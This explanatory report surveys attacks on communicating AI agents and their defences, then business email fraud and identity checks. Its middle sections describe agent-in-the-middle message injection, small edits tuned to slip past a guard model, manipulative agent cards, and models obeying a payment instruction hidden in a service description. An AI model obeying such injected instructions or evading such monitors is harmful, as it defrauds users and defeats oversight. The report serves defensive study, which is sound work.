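Agents need an agreed format for asking tools and other agents to do things. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol covers requests to tools such as databases and payment services. A tool's provider runs a server that describes each tool in ordinary language, and the agent's model reads the descriptions and chooses what to use. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, covers tasks that agents give to other agents, including those of other organisations.

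An agent that uses Agent2Agent learns about another agent from its agent card, a short file at a standard web address. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes the process. The card gives the agent's name, a description of its skills and the address for sending it tasks. A client agent fetches the card, and its model uses the description to decide whether to use that agent. If so, the client sends the task and receives the result, without any person having to review the card.

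Both protocols rely mostly on ordinary web security. Agent2Agent providers can also require a login or sign their cards, but they don't have to. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither protocol yet gives agents a standard identity. The bookkeeper's assistant can therefore confirm that it has reached the supplier's web domain, but not which model is answering, whose instructions that model is following, or whether the model is authorised to change bank details.

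### The agent-in-the-middle attack

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this kind of interception. In the experiment, groups of agents solve a problem together by exchanging messages. The attacker controls only the messages arriving at one agent, the victim, and can't alter the agents, their tools or the messages between the others. The attacker knows the group's task, but not how the group is organised or which models it uses.

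The attacker runs a separate language model that reads each intercepted message, assesses how far its last attempt moved the group towards the attacker's goal, and writes a new instruction suited to the victim's role. If the victim complies, it spreads the damage through its own replies, which the other agents accept as a colleague's work. This attack is closer to prompt injection through a captured channel than to editing an invoice, because the attacker's text contains instructions for the victim.

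He and colleagues built their groups with two toolkits, AutoGen and Camel, and ran them on GPT-4o, now an old model. They tried to make the group either refuse to help or produce a specific bad output. The bad output was an answer shifted four letters along on multiple-choice questions, and an added function that scanned the user's folders on programming tasks. The table gives some of the AutoGen results.

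| Arrangement | Who talks to whom | Shifted answer, biology questions | Added function, programming tasks | Refusal, biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each of three agents passes its work to the next | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree | Pairs of agents discuss, then report to a parent agent | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete | Three agents all talk to each other | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
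| Random | Four agents with connections that vary by task | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

The lowest success rate in any of the 64 combinations tested was 40.7%. The shifted answers succeeded least often because they were plainly wrong, and agents that could discuss them sometimes objected, which agents in a chain could not do. The added function succeeded more often, probably because the program still did what the user had asked.

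The attack's success also depended on the victim's position. In the complete arrangement, the success rate for shifted answers was 43.9% when the attacker intercepted messages to the second speaker and 95.3% when it intercepted messages to the last. A company that can protect only some of the links between its agents should probably start with those closest to the final decision.

He and colleagues also attacked two existing programs, MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, the unwanted function appeared in 75.7% to 100% of tasks, depending on the victim's role and the task set. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the chief executive or the chief product officer, but worked 45% to 69% of the time through the chief technology officer or the programmer. They attribute the failed attacks to ChatDev's rules, which fix the goal and output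 of each phase of work. Narrow roles seem to have protected agents that had no reason to handle code, but not those whose job was to write it.

### Getting between two agents

Like the Infinite Impostor, the experiment starts with the attacker already in position. In the scenario that He and colleagues have in mind, agents on different servers exchange messages over a network open to eavesdropping. But Yan, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* that toolkits such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly pass messages inside ordinary program code. Someone who could change those messages would usually control the computer already, and could do worse things. When agents do communicate over the internet, encryption keeps out an intruder who controls only the network.

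An attacker may find it easier to corrupt the directory that tells agents where to find each other. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, examined three systems through which agents buy services and make payments. Agents built with one of them, Fetch.ai's uAgents, look up each other's addresses in a central registry, and the software accepted the registry's answer without checking a signature. When Louck set up a false registry and connected the real software to it, the software sent a message containing a mock payment credential to the attacker's server. The attacker could presumably then forward the message to its proper destination and act as a relay.

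Another platform, Coralos, was vulnerable to an attack much like the packaging fraud. When it hires an agent from another server, it requests a cryptocurrency wallet address from that server and pays whatever address it receives. Louck's test server returned the attacker's address, and Coralos accepted it. The attack didn't rely on deceiving a model, so a better model would not have helped.

Louck reports that such attacks succeed 100% of the time, assuming the attacker already controls the registry, the partner's server or the internet lookup that leads to them. This figure doesn't measure how hard it is to gain that control.

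### Small changes over many rounds

Text that tells an agent to refuse every question is easy to spot. In a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Yan and colleagues designed an attack to get past a guard. Their attacker can capture several links between agents and watch them for a long time. In each round, a planning model either picks an agent to mislead and a way to do it, or leaves the messages alone. If it picks an agent, the attacker rewrites the intercepted message, keeping its meaning and wording close to the original as measured by two similarity scores.

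The planner's training data came from a search through many sequences of small changes, tried on simulated groups of agents. A second model estimated how much each change had harmed the group's work, and the planner was trained to prefer the more harmful option in each pair. The planner had only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but trained planners of about this size beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not been trained for the task. The attack may therefore be cheap to run, although preparing it takes skill.

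The guard was a larger model that checked whether each message fitted its sender, was relevant to the task and contained anything suspicious. The new attack reached its goal in 71.8% to 95.3% of tasks, depending on the task and arrangement. Its stealth score, apparently the share of messages that the guard let pass, was between 67.5% and 82.6%, compared with 29.6% to 48.5% for the version of the agent-in-the-middle attack that aims for a specific output. The new attack also usually succeeded more often, although on programming tasks in a chain it reached 74.7% and the older attack 77.9%.

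The main gain is concealment. Yan and colleagues reason that the attacker spreads a large change over several small edits because one small edit does little and one large edit attracts attention. In the packaging case, an intruder who wanted the customer's agents to drop the supplier could add a slight doubt about delivery times to one message, soften praise in another, and round up a price in a third.

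The researchers did not test a version of the attack limited to one round, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the number of rounds. When they removed the rule that kept the meaning close to the original, the stealth score on their most complex tasks fell from 78.6% to 53.6%, while success barely changed. Limits on each rewrite may therefore matter as much as spreading the changes over several rounds. The comparison also favoured the new attack, which could choose a goal to suit each task. The older attack's figures were averages over strongly and weakly persuasive wordings, so they understate how well it works with strong ones.

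A guard that misses three in four altered messages can still make a long campaign risky for an attacker. If each altered message had a 75% chance of passing, independently of the others, four in a row would all pass only 32% of the time. But a thief who wants to redirect a payment only needs to change a few digits in one invoice, which leaves it almost identical to the original.

### Three ways to abuse an established link

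Suppose the two companies' agents have exchanged invoices for a year without trouble. A false account number could reach the bookkeeper's assistant in three ways, and each needs a different defence.

An intruder could alter a message in transit, so that the assistant receives a wrong number even though the supplier's agent sent the right one and both agents are working as their owners intended.

The supplier's agent could also have changed since the customer approved it. Suppose the customer's company reviewed the agent a year ago and added it to a list of trusted partners. Last week, an intruder broke into the supplier's server and replaced the agent's card, its instructions or one of its tools. The agent still has the same address, and its messages arrive exactly as it sent them.

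Finally, the approved agent could misuse a session that the customer's side opened for a legitimate purpose. While answering a question about an invoice, it might also ask the assistant to update the supplier's bank details or reveal what rival suppliers charge. Security researchers call it agent session smuggling when an agent slips extra instructions into an open session. The agent's owner may be dishonest, or someone else may be controlling the agent.

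### What a valid signature proves

Signatures work well against alteration in transit. The supplier's agent uses its private key to calculate a signature from the invoice's exact contents. If anyone changes a single digit, the signature no longer matches, and the intruder can't make a new one without the key. The same check would have stopped the attacker's instructions in the agent-in-the-middle experiments if the victim had refused unsigned messages, though He and colleagues did not test this.

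Louck tested signatures using a filter that sits between agents and the services they use. The filter blocks any registry answer that lacks a valid signature. Each signature also covers the time and a single-use number, so an attacker can't record an answer and send it again later. The filter cut the success rate of the false-registry attacks from 100% to zero. It blocked none of 10,000 harmless requests, and checking a signature took about a fifth of a millisecond. However, Louck designed both the attacks and the filter. The defence also works only if registries begin signing their answers.

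A signature can't show that the signer has been compromised. The customer's software uses the supplier's public key to check only whether somebody with the matching private key signed these exact contents. If an intruder on the supplier's server signs a false invoice with the private key, it passes this check just as a genuine invoice would. The intruder may not even need to copy the key, because giving a false account number to the program that signs the invoices would be enough.

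Louck acknowledges that a signature made with a stolen key still passes verification, and suggests requiring a second signature from another party or recording signed entries in a public log. A second signature would help if the two keys were stored in different places and the second signer checked what it was signing. A log would let the supplier discover an entry it never made, though perhaps only after the customer had paid.

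### When a trusted agent changes

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over a legitimate provider's web domain and replaces its agent card. They rate this as more serious than a false card from an unknown provider, because the attacker inherits whatever trust the provider has earned, such as a place on an approved list. A signature on the card would not be a sufficient defence, since a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or instructions meant for the model that reads it.

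A survey of 36.1 million web domains found only 310 valid agent cards. Two people reviewed all of them and classed 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised an agent called Einstein, saying it "should be the top recommendation" for certain questions about cryptocurrency. This was the one attempt the survey found to influence other agents' choices, but the reviewers judged only the text of the cards, not how the agents behaved.

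The researchers also built a checker that uses a language model to look for manipulation in cards. They made ten altered versions of each of 60 harmless cards from their survey. With GPT-5.5, the checker caught 97.0% of the alterations and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. It flagged 39 of the 310 real cards, including 25 of the 28 that the reviewers distrusted and 14 false alarms. Detection varied widely by model, from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models on a separate set of 260 invented cards.

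These results measure whether the checker detects a bad card, not whether the card would have fooled an agent. Louck has some evidence from a similar attack on agents, in which a payment service's description included an instruction to send money to the attacker. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash and a Mistral model followed the instruction in at least 99% of trials and GPT-4o in 68%, while two Claude models and Gemini Pro never did. A company may therefore be able to avoid much of the danger by choosing a more resistant model.

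It would also make sense to compare each new card from an established partner with the last approved one. A card that changes the address for tasks deserves attention even if its text looks harmless. The checker examines only the current card, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave attackers who modify cards over time to future work. They note that the Model Context Protocol has a related weakness, since a server can change its list of tools during a session.

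### Checking what is running

An agent can change while the card describing it stays the same. Attestation checks the agent itself, using software to measure what is running and compare the result with an approved record. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines attestation with certificates, which tie each agent's key to its organisation, and with rules about what an outside agent may do. The paper adds these checks one at a time to a simulated network and tests 14 attacks against agents built on five different models. The table shows how often the system stopped some of these attacks.

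| Attack | No checks | All checks | Main check against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the agent's model for another | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned one | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
| Someone rewrites the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| A partner's agent asks for a change it has no right to make | 15% | 71% | Rule applied to each action |
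| Someone repeats an old transaction | 15% | 75% | Rule applied to each action |
| An agent inside the organisation is compromised | 44% | 67% | None specifically |
| Someone hides instructions in the data an agent reads | 51% | 52% | None |

The first three attacks involve changes made after approval. Certificates had no reliable effect on them because the agent's key stayed the same, whereas attestation stopped every attempt. Across the 11 attacks that the researchers measured at every stage, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%, while ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before. The researchers treat differences of 10 to 25 percentage points as noise, so the apparent improvement against a compromised agent may not be real.

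The simulation made attestation easier than it would be in practice. All the organisations ran inside one program, and the check compared an agent's setup with a record the same program held. The packaging customer would instead have to rely on a report from the supplier's computer. Nguyen and Husain have released software that sends such reports between organisations, but their results come from the simulation. They say the software can't detect a false report from a compromised computer. An intruder who controlled the supplier's server could alter the agent and still report the approved version.

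In mutual attestation, two agents prove to each other what they are before they begin work. Zou and colleagues propose this in a position paper, as part of a design in which an agent's identity covers its developer, code, operator and the setting it runs in, each proved separately. An intruder who took over the operator's servers could not pass off different code as the developer's. The paper includes no measurements.

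Even perfect attestation would not guarantee a correct account number in the packaging case, because the supplier's agent might be running exactly the approved model, tools and instructions but reading the number from a database that an intruder had edited.

### A legitimate partner that oversteps

One of the attacks in Nguyen and Husain's simulation resembles session smuggling. An agent at one organisation asked an agent at another to mark a student as having graduated. The first agent had a valid certificate and an approved setup. In a run with no checks, the second agent saved the change and reported that it had done so. In a protected run, the request passed the identity, certificate and attestation checks, and only a rule against organisations changing each other's records stopped it.

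That rule worked because it applied to the action, regardless of how the request was worded. A similar rule could prevent any outside agent from changing a supplier's bank details during a session. But the rules in the simulation allowed organisations to read most of each other's records, so an agent that smuggled in a question about a rival's prices could have received an answer. In another attack, an agent combined private data from two offices. The system flagged this for review instead of blocking it, because a legitimate task could look exactly the same.

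An organisation can also cut off a partner that it knows to be compromised. In the simulation, introducing this measure increased the proportion of such a partner's attacks that were stopped from 37% to 93%. But somebody has to discover the compromise first, which is difficult if the intruder behaves normally until the day of the payment.

An outsider who steals access to an open session can also look like a legitimate partner. Coralos put the secret that identified each agent's session in a web address, and its default settings copied that address into the server's logs. Louck extracted a secret from the logs within 138 milliseconds of the session's start and used it to connect as the agent. The filter could only warn about this weakness, because only the platform could fix it, by no longer putting secrets in addresses.

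Records of delegated authority are meant to show whether a person approved a request. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed record that travels with a task. It names the person who authorised the task, describes what they allowed, and gains a signed entry each time one agent passes the work to another. Any later agent can check the whole record with one public key and the session's identifier, without contacting a central service. Changing or removing an earlier entry invalidates the signatures that follow.

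If the bookkeeper had authorised her assistant only to fetch an invoice, the record would show that nobody had approved a change of bank details. But the record would not block the change, since Dalugoda leaves enforcement to the software that receives it. The scheme assumes that no attacker has the issuer's private key. It also can't detect a genuine agent that adds a properly signed but misleading account of what it is doing. In the first version, every signature uses the issuer's key, so a valid entry doesn't prove which agent wrote it. If agents held copies of that key, an attacker who compromised one agent could forge a whole record.

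Zou and colleagues would build the limits into the signed credentials themselves, so that each party can pass on only permissions it already has. An assistant with permission to read invoices could not give another agent permission to pay them. This should contain an agent that tries to exceed its permissions, but it doesn't stop one that misuses the permissions it properly holds. The supplier's agent needs permission to send invoices, and it could use that same permission to send a false one.

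### Scoring what messages say

The remaining approach is to judge the content of each message. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores messages on factual accuracy, logic, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality. It measures a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly the model draws on each part of a text, rather than asking the model for its opinion. The paper found that untrustworthy messages produced different patterns of attention from sound ones, and it uses simple statistical models trained to recognise these patterns.

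The lead author also led the work on the agent-in-the-middle attack, and the team tested the scoring against it. The system caught 79.5–87.1% of the attacker's messages and reduced the attack's success rate from 73.5–94.6% to 14.1–24.8%. It also flagged 6.7–9.6% of messages when there was no attack. A stricter policy, which removed any agent that had most of its recent messages flagged, cut the attack's success rate to 2.5% or less. In a relay, however, this policy could remove an honest agent whose incoming messages the attacker controls, and shutting that agent out may be enough for the attacker.

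These tests used only the version of the attack that makes agents refuse to help, which is the easiest to recognise. The scoring also reduced the harm from less obvious attacks, such as one that inserted errors into agents' work. In one test on physics questions, that attack raised the error rate from 41.7% to 62.6%, and scoring brought it down to 47.1%. The team did not test the gradual tampering described by Yan and colleagues.

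He, Dai and colleagues also did not test an attacker who tries to evade the scoring. They argue that such an attacker would need access to the scoring system to see which messages pass, and that this is unrealistic because the system is closed to outsiders. But they used a publicly available model and released their code, so an attacker could practise on a copy. Yan and colleagues did something similar when they trained their planner on simulated groups.

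A false invoice would be hard to detect even without such practice. It can be logical, relevant, unbiased, clear and well written, so only a check of its factual accuracy would expose it. Accuracy was the scoring system's weakest category. Used alone, the attention-based test wrongly flagged 33% of messages that contained no factual error. Uncertain cases therefore went to a model that could search the web, but a supplier's bank account number is unlikely to be there.

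## Why checks on new contacts miss an established one

A rental platform may ask a new landlord for a passport, and a mail program may warn its user about an unfamiliar sender. Once the landlord or the sender is familiar, these first-contact checks don't normally run again. Zafar and colleagues call this treating identity as a "static checkpoint". As applied to interception, the argument has four steps:

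1. Many defences run when someone opens an account or first makes contact.
2. The result carries over to whatever that account does afterwards.
3. In an intercepted relationship, both people passed these checks long ago.
4. So nothing prompts a new check when an intruder arrives.

Document checks, badges and unknown-sender warnings are used early in a relationship. Their results usually carry over to later contact, mainly because rechecking everybody would be slow and annoying. However, email systems can check a sender's domain on every message, and some services check again when a user logs in from a new device.

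Whether the relationship has "already passed" depends on how the intruder got in. Someone who takes over the packaging supplier's real account, or links a hidden device to it, is using an account that has been trusted for six years. A lookalike address is a new contact, even if it imitates an old one. The thief who got between the Israeli start-up and its investor wrote to each of them from an address they had never dealt with.

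The argument seems right about defences that respond only to new contacts. Its conclusion is too broad, though, because a change of bank details, a strange login or a contact's new encryption key can also prompt a check.

### Email domain authentication

Basic email lets anyone write the supplier's address in the "From" line. Two older standards partly address this. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending side adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks against a public key the domain's owner published. But the domain checked by either standard doesn't have to match the address in the "From" line, so a fraudster could pass both checks with their own domain while showing the reader the supplier's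 address.

DMARC closes that gap. Under the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM and the domain that passed matches the one in the "From" line. The owner of the "From" domain decides whether the match must be exact or whether the two domains can differ if they belong to the same organisation. The owner can also ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail, but receivers don't have to comply.

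This check applies equally to old contacts, so a forged supplier address fails in the sixth year just as it would have on the first day. DKIM also partly protects against changes in transit, because its signature normally covers the message text. An intruder could still edit the invoice on the supplier's server before the message is signed, or in the customer's mailbox after the check.

According to Herr and Levine, a DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the domain's use for that message, which proves very little about who wrote it. DMARC does not cover lookalike domains, misleading display names or the content of messages. A thief who writes from the supplier's hijacked account uses the supplier's authorised mail system, so the message passes.

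IRONSCALES's *BEC Wire Diversion via Compromised Authenticated Vendor* describes a request to send payments to a new bank account, sent from the real domain of a refrigerated-transport company. SPF failed because the message had travelled through a security company's server, but DKIM and DMARC passed. The remaining clues were a generic greeting, no mention of an order or invoice, and a phone number that didn't match the company's public contact details. IRONSCALES sells email security, so it has an interest in showing that the standard checks are not enough, but Herr and Levine's account of DMARC supports the point.

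In their study of hijacked work accounts, Ho and colleagues concluded that if a phishing email passed SPF or DKIM, it came from a compromised account inside the organisation rather than from an outsider forging the address. They found at least one such incident within seven months at 14% of the organisations they sampled at random.

Most phishing emails don't forge the sender's address. *PiMRef* (2025), a paper on detecting phishing, found forged addresses in only 10% of the emails in one public archive. The other 90% came from accounts or domains that the attackers controlled, and claimed a false identity in the name or the text. This may be partly because domain authentication discourages forgery. That protection depends on correct settings, however. Microsoft has reported phishing campaigns that exploited complicated mail routing and misconfigured spoofing protection to send forged emails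 that looked internal.

### Warnings about unfamiliar senders

Unknown-sender warnings flag contacts who are new or rare, whether or not they are honest. Microsoft's guide to its anti-phishing settings describes a warning that appears the first time someone receives a message from a sender, or when they don't often hear from that sender. A genuine supplier who invoices once a year could therefore trigger it every time, and staff may learn to ignore it.

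Microsoft also sells a stronger protection against impersonation. In each policy, an administrator lists up to 350 people and 50 outside domains that fraudsters are likely to imitate, and the software looks for senders who resemble them. But when the software also uses its record of each person's usual contacts, the protection "doesn't work if the sender and recipient have previously communicated via email".

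This exemption is a sensible way to prevent false alarms. In Microsoft's example, a company's chief executive has the same name as someone who works for one of its vendors. Without it, staff who regularly write to the vendor would get warnings about a person they know, so the software treats their past correspondence as evidence that the sender is genuine. In the packaging case, the same rule would exempt the thief who has taken over the supplier's account.

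A lookalike address could also gain the exemption over time. In the start-up fraud, the first email from each false address might have triggered a warning, but after a few replies the address would have had a history with the recipient. An attacker who relays messages through lookalike addresses is therefore most at risk of detection at the start.

Signal and some other messaging apps use message requests, which make the recipient accept an unknown account before a conversation can begin. Acceptance applies to the account, whoever is using it, so if an intruder links a hidden device to a supplier's account that a customer has already accepted, the customer sees no new request. A fraudster who uses a new account with a copy of the supplier's photo must send a request, but the customer may accept it because the face is familiar.

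### Documents, badges and reputations

An identity-document check shows that someone presented an acceptable document when the account was opened. A texted code shows that someone could receive messages at a certain number. A verified badge shows other users that the platform has checked something of this kind, though they may not know what.

Zafar and colleagues also say that attackers can now pass these checks with AI-generated documents that fool the software, or with phone numbers rented from farms that offer millions of them. Such fakes matter little when the relationship already exists. The packaging supplier's documents were real, so even a perfect forgery test six years ago would not have stopped this week's thief. Stricter checks at sign-up would help against invented landlords, but here they might make matters slightly worse, because a stolen account is more valuable if it has a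 badge that is hard to get.

Reputation scores keep changing with an account's behaviour, often as reported by other users. After a takeover, though, the score may not fall until the victims notice and complain, and in the meantime the thief benefits from the owner's good name. IRONSCALES's *Compromised Manufacturer Domain Delivers Toyota Financial Invoice Lures with Perfect Authentication* describes an intruder who used a real mailbox at a manufacturer to write into a thread with more than 20 earlier messages. Filters often treat newly registered domains as suspicious, but the manufacturer's domain was registered in November 2000.

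Limits on new accounts work by making people wait. Zafar and colleagues recommend a strict version, in which an account can make large transactions and access sensitive data only after a period of observed good behaviour, and no identity check can shorten the wait. They accept that this offers little protection against the Infinite Impostor. A platform could restart the waiting period whenever an account resets its password or adds a device. That would probably catch more takeovers, but it would inconvenience everybody who buys a new phone.

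### Three false invoices

Some frauds only look as if they come from within an established relationship. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, someone sent more than a million emails asking companies' accounts departments to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000. Microsoft (2026) reports that each email appeared to come from a senior executive at the recipient's company. The email showed the executive's approval, followed by an invoice from the software company ServiceNow made out to that company, and then a short exchange in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase.

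The attackers invented all of this, and Microsoft found no evidence that they had compromised ServiceNow or the other organisations they named. They had registered a lookalike of ServiceNow's domain on 31 July, three days before the campaign, along with another domain to receive replies. The executives' names did not match the sending addresses, and the "forwarded" messages lacked the header details that real ones carry. The story was also inconsistent, because the executive had supposedly told ServiceNow to send the invoice straight to the accounts department but then appeared to forward it personally.

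The choice of conversation was clever, though, because an accounts clerk would not expect to have a copy of an exchange between two executives, and so would not find it odd that the messages were missing from their own mailbox. Microsoft thinks the attackers probably used AI to build the template, because the emails' code contained long explanatory comments and neatly labelled sections, but it says these signs don't establish how much AI contributed. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, quotes a security specialist who says AI is making established frauds like this one more sophisticated and easier to scale.

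The table compares this campaign with a plain invoice from a stranger and with a reply from the packaging supplier's hijacked account, assuming the recipient's company has turned the checks on.

| Check | Stranger's invoice | Fabricated thread from a new sender | Reply from the supplier's hijacked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain authentication | Passes if the stranger has set up their own domain properly | Can pass, because the executive's name is only a display name | Passes |
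| Unknown-sender warning | Should appear | Should appear | Doesn't appear if the supplier writes often |
| Impersonation protection | Finds nothing if the stranger imitates nobody | Can flag the executive's name, if an administrator has listed it | Doesn't apply, because the two have corresponded before |
| Age of the domains involved | Often new | Three days for the ServiceNow lookalike and the reply address | As old as the supplier's business |
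| Earlier messages | None | Text pasted into one email | Real, and in both mailboxes |

First-contact checks can therefore catch both the fabricated thread and the lookalike email that deceived the town of Surfside Beach. Each email described an existing business relationship, but the fraudster sent it from an address newer than that relationship.

Cases like these probably make up most of the attempts. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026, and says most of them used low-effort, generic messages. First-contact checks are therefore still worth keeping, even though a hijacked account can get past them. But Microsoft was counting attempts, and a single reply in a real thread may earn a thief more than thousands of generic emails. For compromised accounts, *PiMRef* recommends other measures, such as looking for unusual changes in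 a sender's history and controlling how a company approves payments.

### Zero trust

One solution to the problem of old results is to keep checking. Zero trust is an approach to security in which people don't get access just because they are on the company's network or have logged in before. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) describes a version in which software evaluates each request for a resource when somebody makes it. It considers the person's identity and role, the condition of their device, their location, the sensitivity of the resource, and whether their behaviour fits their usual pattern. It also keeps assessing the risk after granting access.

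Repeating checks during a session can catch some takeovers that a single login check would miss. A thief who copies the supplier's session token and uses it on a different computer in another country may fail the next check on device or location. The Darktrace case described earlier began with a login of this kind.

Repeated checks help much less when they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a check misses an intruder one time in ten. Ten independent checks would all miss the same intruder about once in ten billion attempts. But if all ten accept a valid session token, a thief who has the token passes every check.

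Attackers target such tokens on a large scale. Microsoft (2026) describes an April 2026 campaign that used fake workplace conduct notices to lead people into an adversary-in-the-middle attack on their logins. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft: Phishing campaign used fake compliance notices to compromise employee accounts* (2026), the campaign targeted more than 35,000 people at 13,000 organisations, though Microsoft didn't say how many accounts the attackers took over.

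A zero-trust system that judges each request separately can also miss an attacker who stays within the user's normal role, according to a SecurityWeek article on NIST's guidance. A system that also considers recent activity is more likely to detect stolen credentials, provided the thief does something unusual. Reading the supplier's mail and answering a customer's question about an invoice would not look unusual, because the supplier does both every day.

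Zero trust has a more basic limit in the packaging case. It protects an organisation's own resources, so the supplier's system may challenge the thief's login, but the customer never sees the result. The customer's real bookkeeper enters the new bank details, using her own laptop in her usual office and doing her job. Her company's system can check her identity repeatedly and be right every time. The fraud succeeds because she has been misled, and identity checks don't test for that.

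Zafar and colleagues criticise zero trust for a different reason. They argue that it depends on reliable verification, and that AI can now produce convincing credentials, documents and biometric samples at negligible cost. That is plausible for a photo of a passport or a recording of a voice, but much less so for a password or a private key, which an attacker has to steal however good their model is. Their conclusion that checking more often won't stop the Infinite Impostor may still be mostly right, because an attacker who has hijacked an account already has real credentials.

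### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is meant to let its holder show that they are a real person, not an AI, without disclosing any personal information. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such credentials, describes three participants. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them a credential, the user presents proof of it, and an online service accepts the proof. Zafar and colleagues discuss a leading version by Adler and colleagues, which uses zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the user holds a valid credential.

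The idea grew out of efforts to stop Sybil attacks, in which one person or program operates many false identities, and it makes sense for that purpose. If a rental platform required a separate credential for each profile, somebody who wanted to run the landlord-and-tenant fraud 10,000 times would need thousands of real people to cooperate. The requirement would protect the scarcity of accounts, which AI agents threaten.

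A credential that proves its holder is human would protect the packaging customer much less. The bookkeeper, the supplier and the thief are all real people, and all three could hold valid credentials. The credential is designed to hide its holder's identity for privacy, so the bookkeeper could not use it to learn who was writing to her. In a relay, she and the supplier could each truthfully prove that they are human without discovering that an agent was passing messages between them. A service could require the same credential each time someone used an account. That would make it harder for a thief to substitute their own, but the credential would then be working as a login, with many of a login's weaknesses.

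*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that proof of personhood limits how many identities people can create but doesn't control what happens to an identity after a system admits it. Even that limit weakens to the extent that people can share or resell their credentials or automated agents can generate them.

Holders may also let software use their accounts. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a related system in which a person vouches for each program that visits a website. It acknowledges that vouching does not show whether the person is reading the site or has left the program to act alone, and that personhood credentials have the same limit. The bookkeeper could properly let her assistant use her verified account. If the assistant then obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice, it would do so under a valid credential.

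Some people would rent out their identities. *Clear Human Web* cites research by Mehta on a marketplace where AI agents offer people a median of $25 for tasks that include credential fraud and bypassing authentication. The proposed system allows each person only a fixed number of identities per site in a given period. Renting one out uses up part of that allowance, which discourages the practice but doesn't prevent it.

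Zafar and colleagues also object that proof-of-humanity systems concentrate power, exclude people and create infrastructure that governments or companies could later use for surveillance. They argue that proving someone is unique worldwide requires a central registry, or several that share enough information to identify people. A system that allows each person a few identities may not need such strict uniqueness, but *Clear Human Web* still depends on a digital identity that a state issues and can revoke. It also excludes anyone who lacks such an identity or a personal device to store it on. If the packaging supplier were in a country outside the scheme, it could not get a credential, even if it had sent honest invoices for years.

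## Whether authentication can stop a relay

Proof of identity is of little use if an intruder can forward it. Zafar and colleagues consider this the hardest case for any identity-based defence. When a hidden agent relays messages between two genuine people, they write, "no actor-authentication scheme, however reliable, can resolve it", because both people authenticate truthfully. If this is right, even a perfect login system would not remove the agent from between the packaging supplier and its customer.

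Many authentication checks that people use every day cannot stop a relay. Checks that tie a proof of identity to one particular connection can, and cryptographers have known how to build them for decades. Their weaknesses are mostly in how people and software use them.

### Forwarding a true answer

An amateur can hold out against two chess grandmasters by playing both at once. Anna opens with white, and the amateur plays her move against Boris, then plays Boris's reply against Anna. The amateur will either draw both games or win one. Anna correctly believes that a grandmaster is choosing the moves against her, but she is wrong about who it is. *Chaum's protocol for detecting man-in-the-middle*, by Sherman, Seymour and colleagues, reports that the cryptographer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn called this the "chess grandmaster attack" and designed a protocol to prevent it.

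In 1987, Yvo Desmedt, Claude Goutier and Samy Bengio described a version involving money, known as mafia fraud. A customer pays for a meal at a restaurant owned by a criminal gang while a gang member buys diamonds in another part of town. The jeweller's machine issues a challenge that only the customer's card can answer. The gang relays the challenge to the card at the restaurant and sends the card's answer back to the jeweller, so the customer pays for the diamonds. Making the card harder to forge would not prevent this, because the gang uses the real card.

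A secret code word is as weak against a relay as a shared memory. If the bookkeeper asks for the agreed word before accepting the new bank details, the agent forwards her question to the supplier and returns the supplier's answer. She learns that the supplier answered her question, but not who wrote the message about the bank details. The agent also learns the code word.

Codes sent by text message fail in this way too, which is how the false login pages described earlier get past them. A relay can forward any answer that is equally valid on every connection. For such checks, Zafar and colleagues are right, and greater reliability makes no difference.

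### A key exchange with small numbers

Encryption gives an intruder a harder problem, as a small example shows. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, two parties agree on a secret key by sending each other numbers that anyone may see. Suppose the customer and the supplier publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. The customer picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23:

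5^6 = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8.

The supplier picks the secret 15 and does the same, which gives 19. Each side then raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder. The customer calculates 19^6 and the supplier 8^15, and both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trying every possibility, so real systems use far larger numbers or a related method based on curves.

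An intruder between the customer and the supplier chooses the secret number 13. The intruder's public number is 21, the remainder when 5^13 is divided by 23. The intruder intercepts the customer's 8 and the supplier's 19, and sends 21 to both sides instead.

| | No intruder | Intruder with secret 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (secret 6) sends | 8 | 8 |
| Supplier (secret 15) sends | 19 | 19 |
| Customer receives | 19 | 21 |
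| Supplier receives | 8 | 21 |
| Customer's key | 2 | 18 |
| Supplier's key | 2 | 7 |

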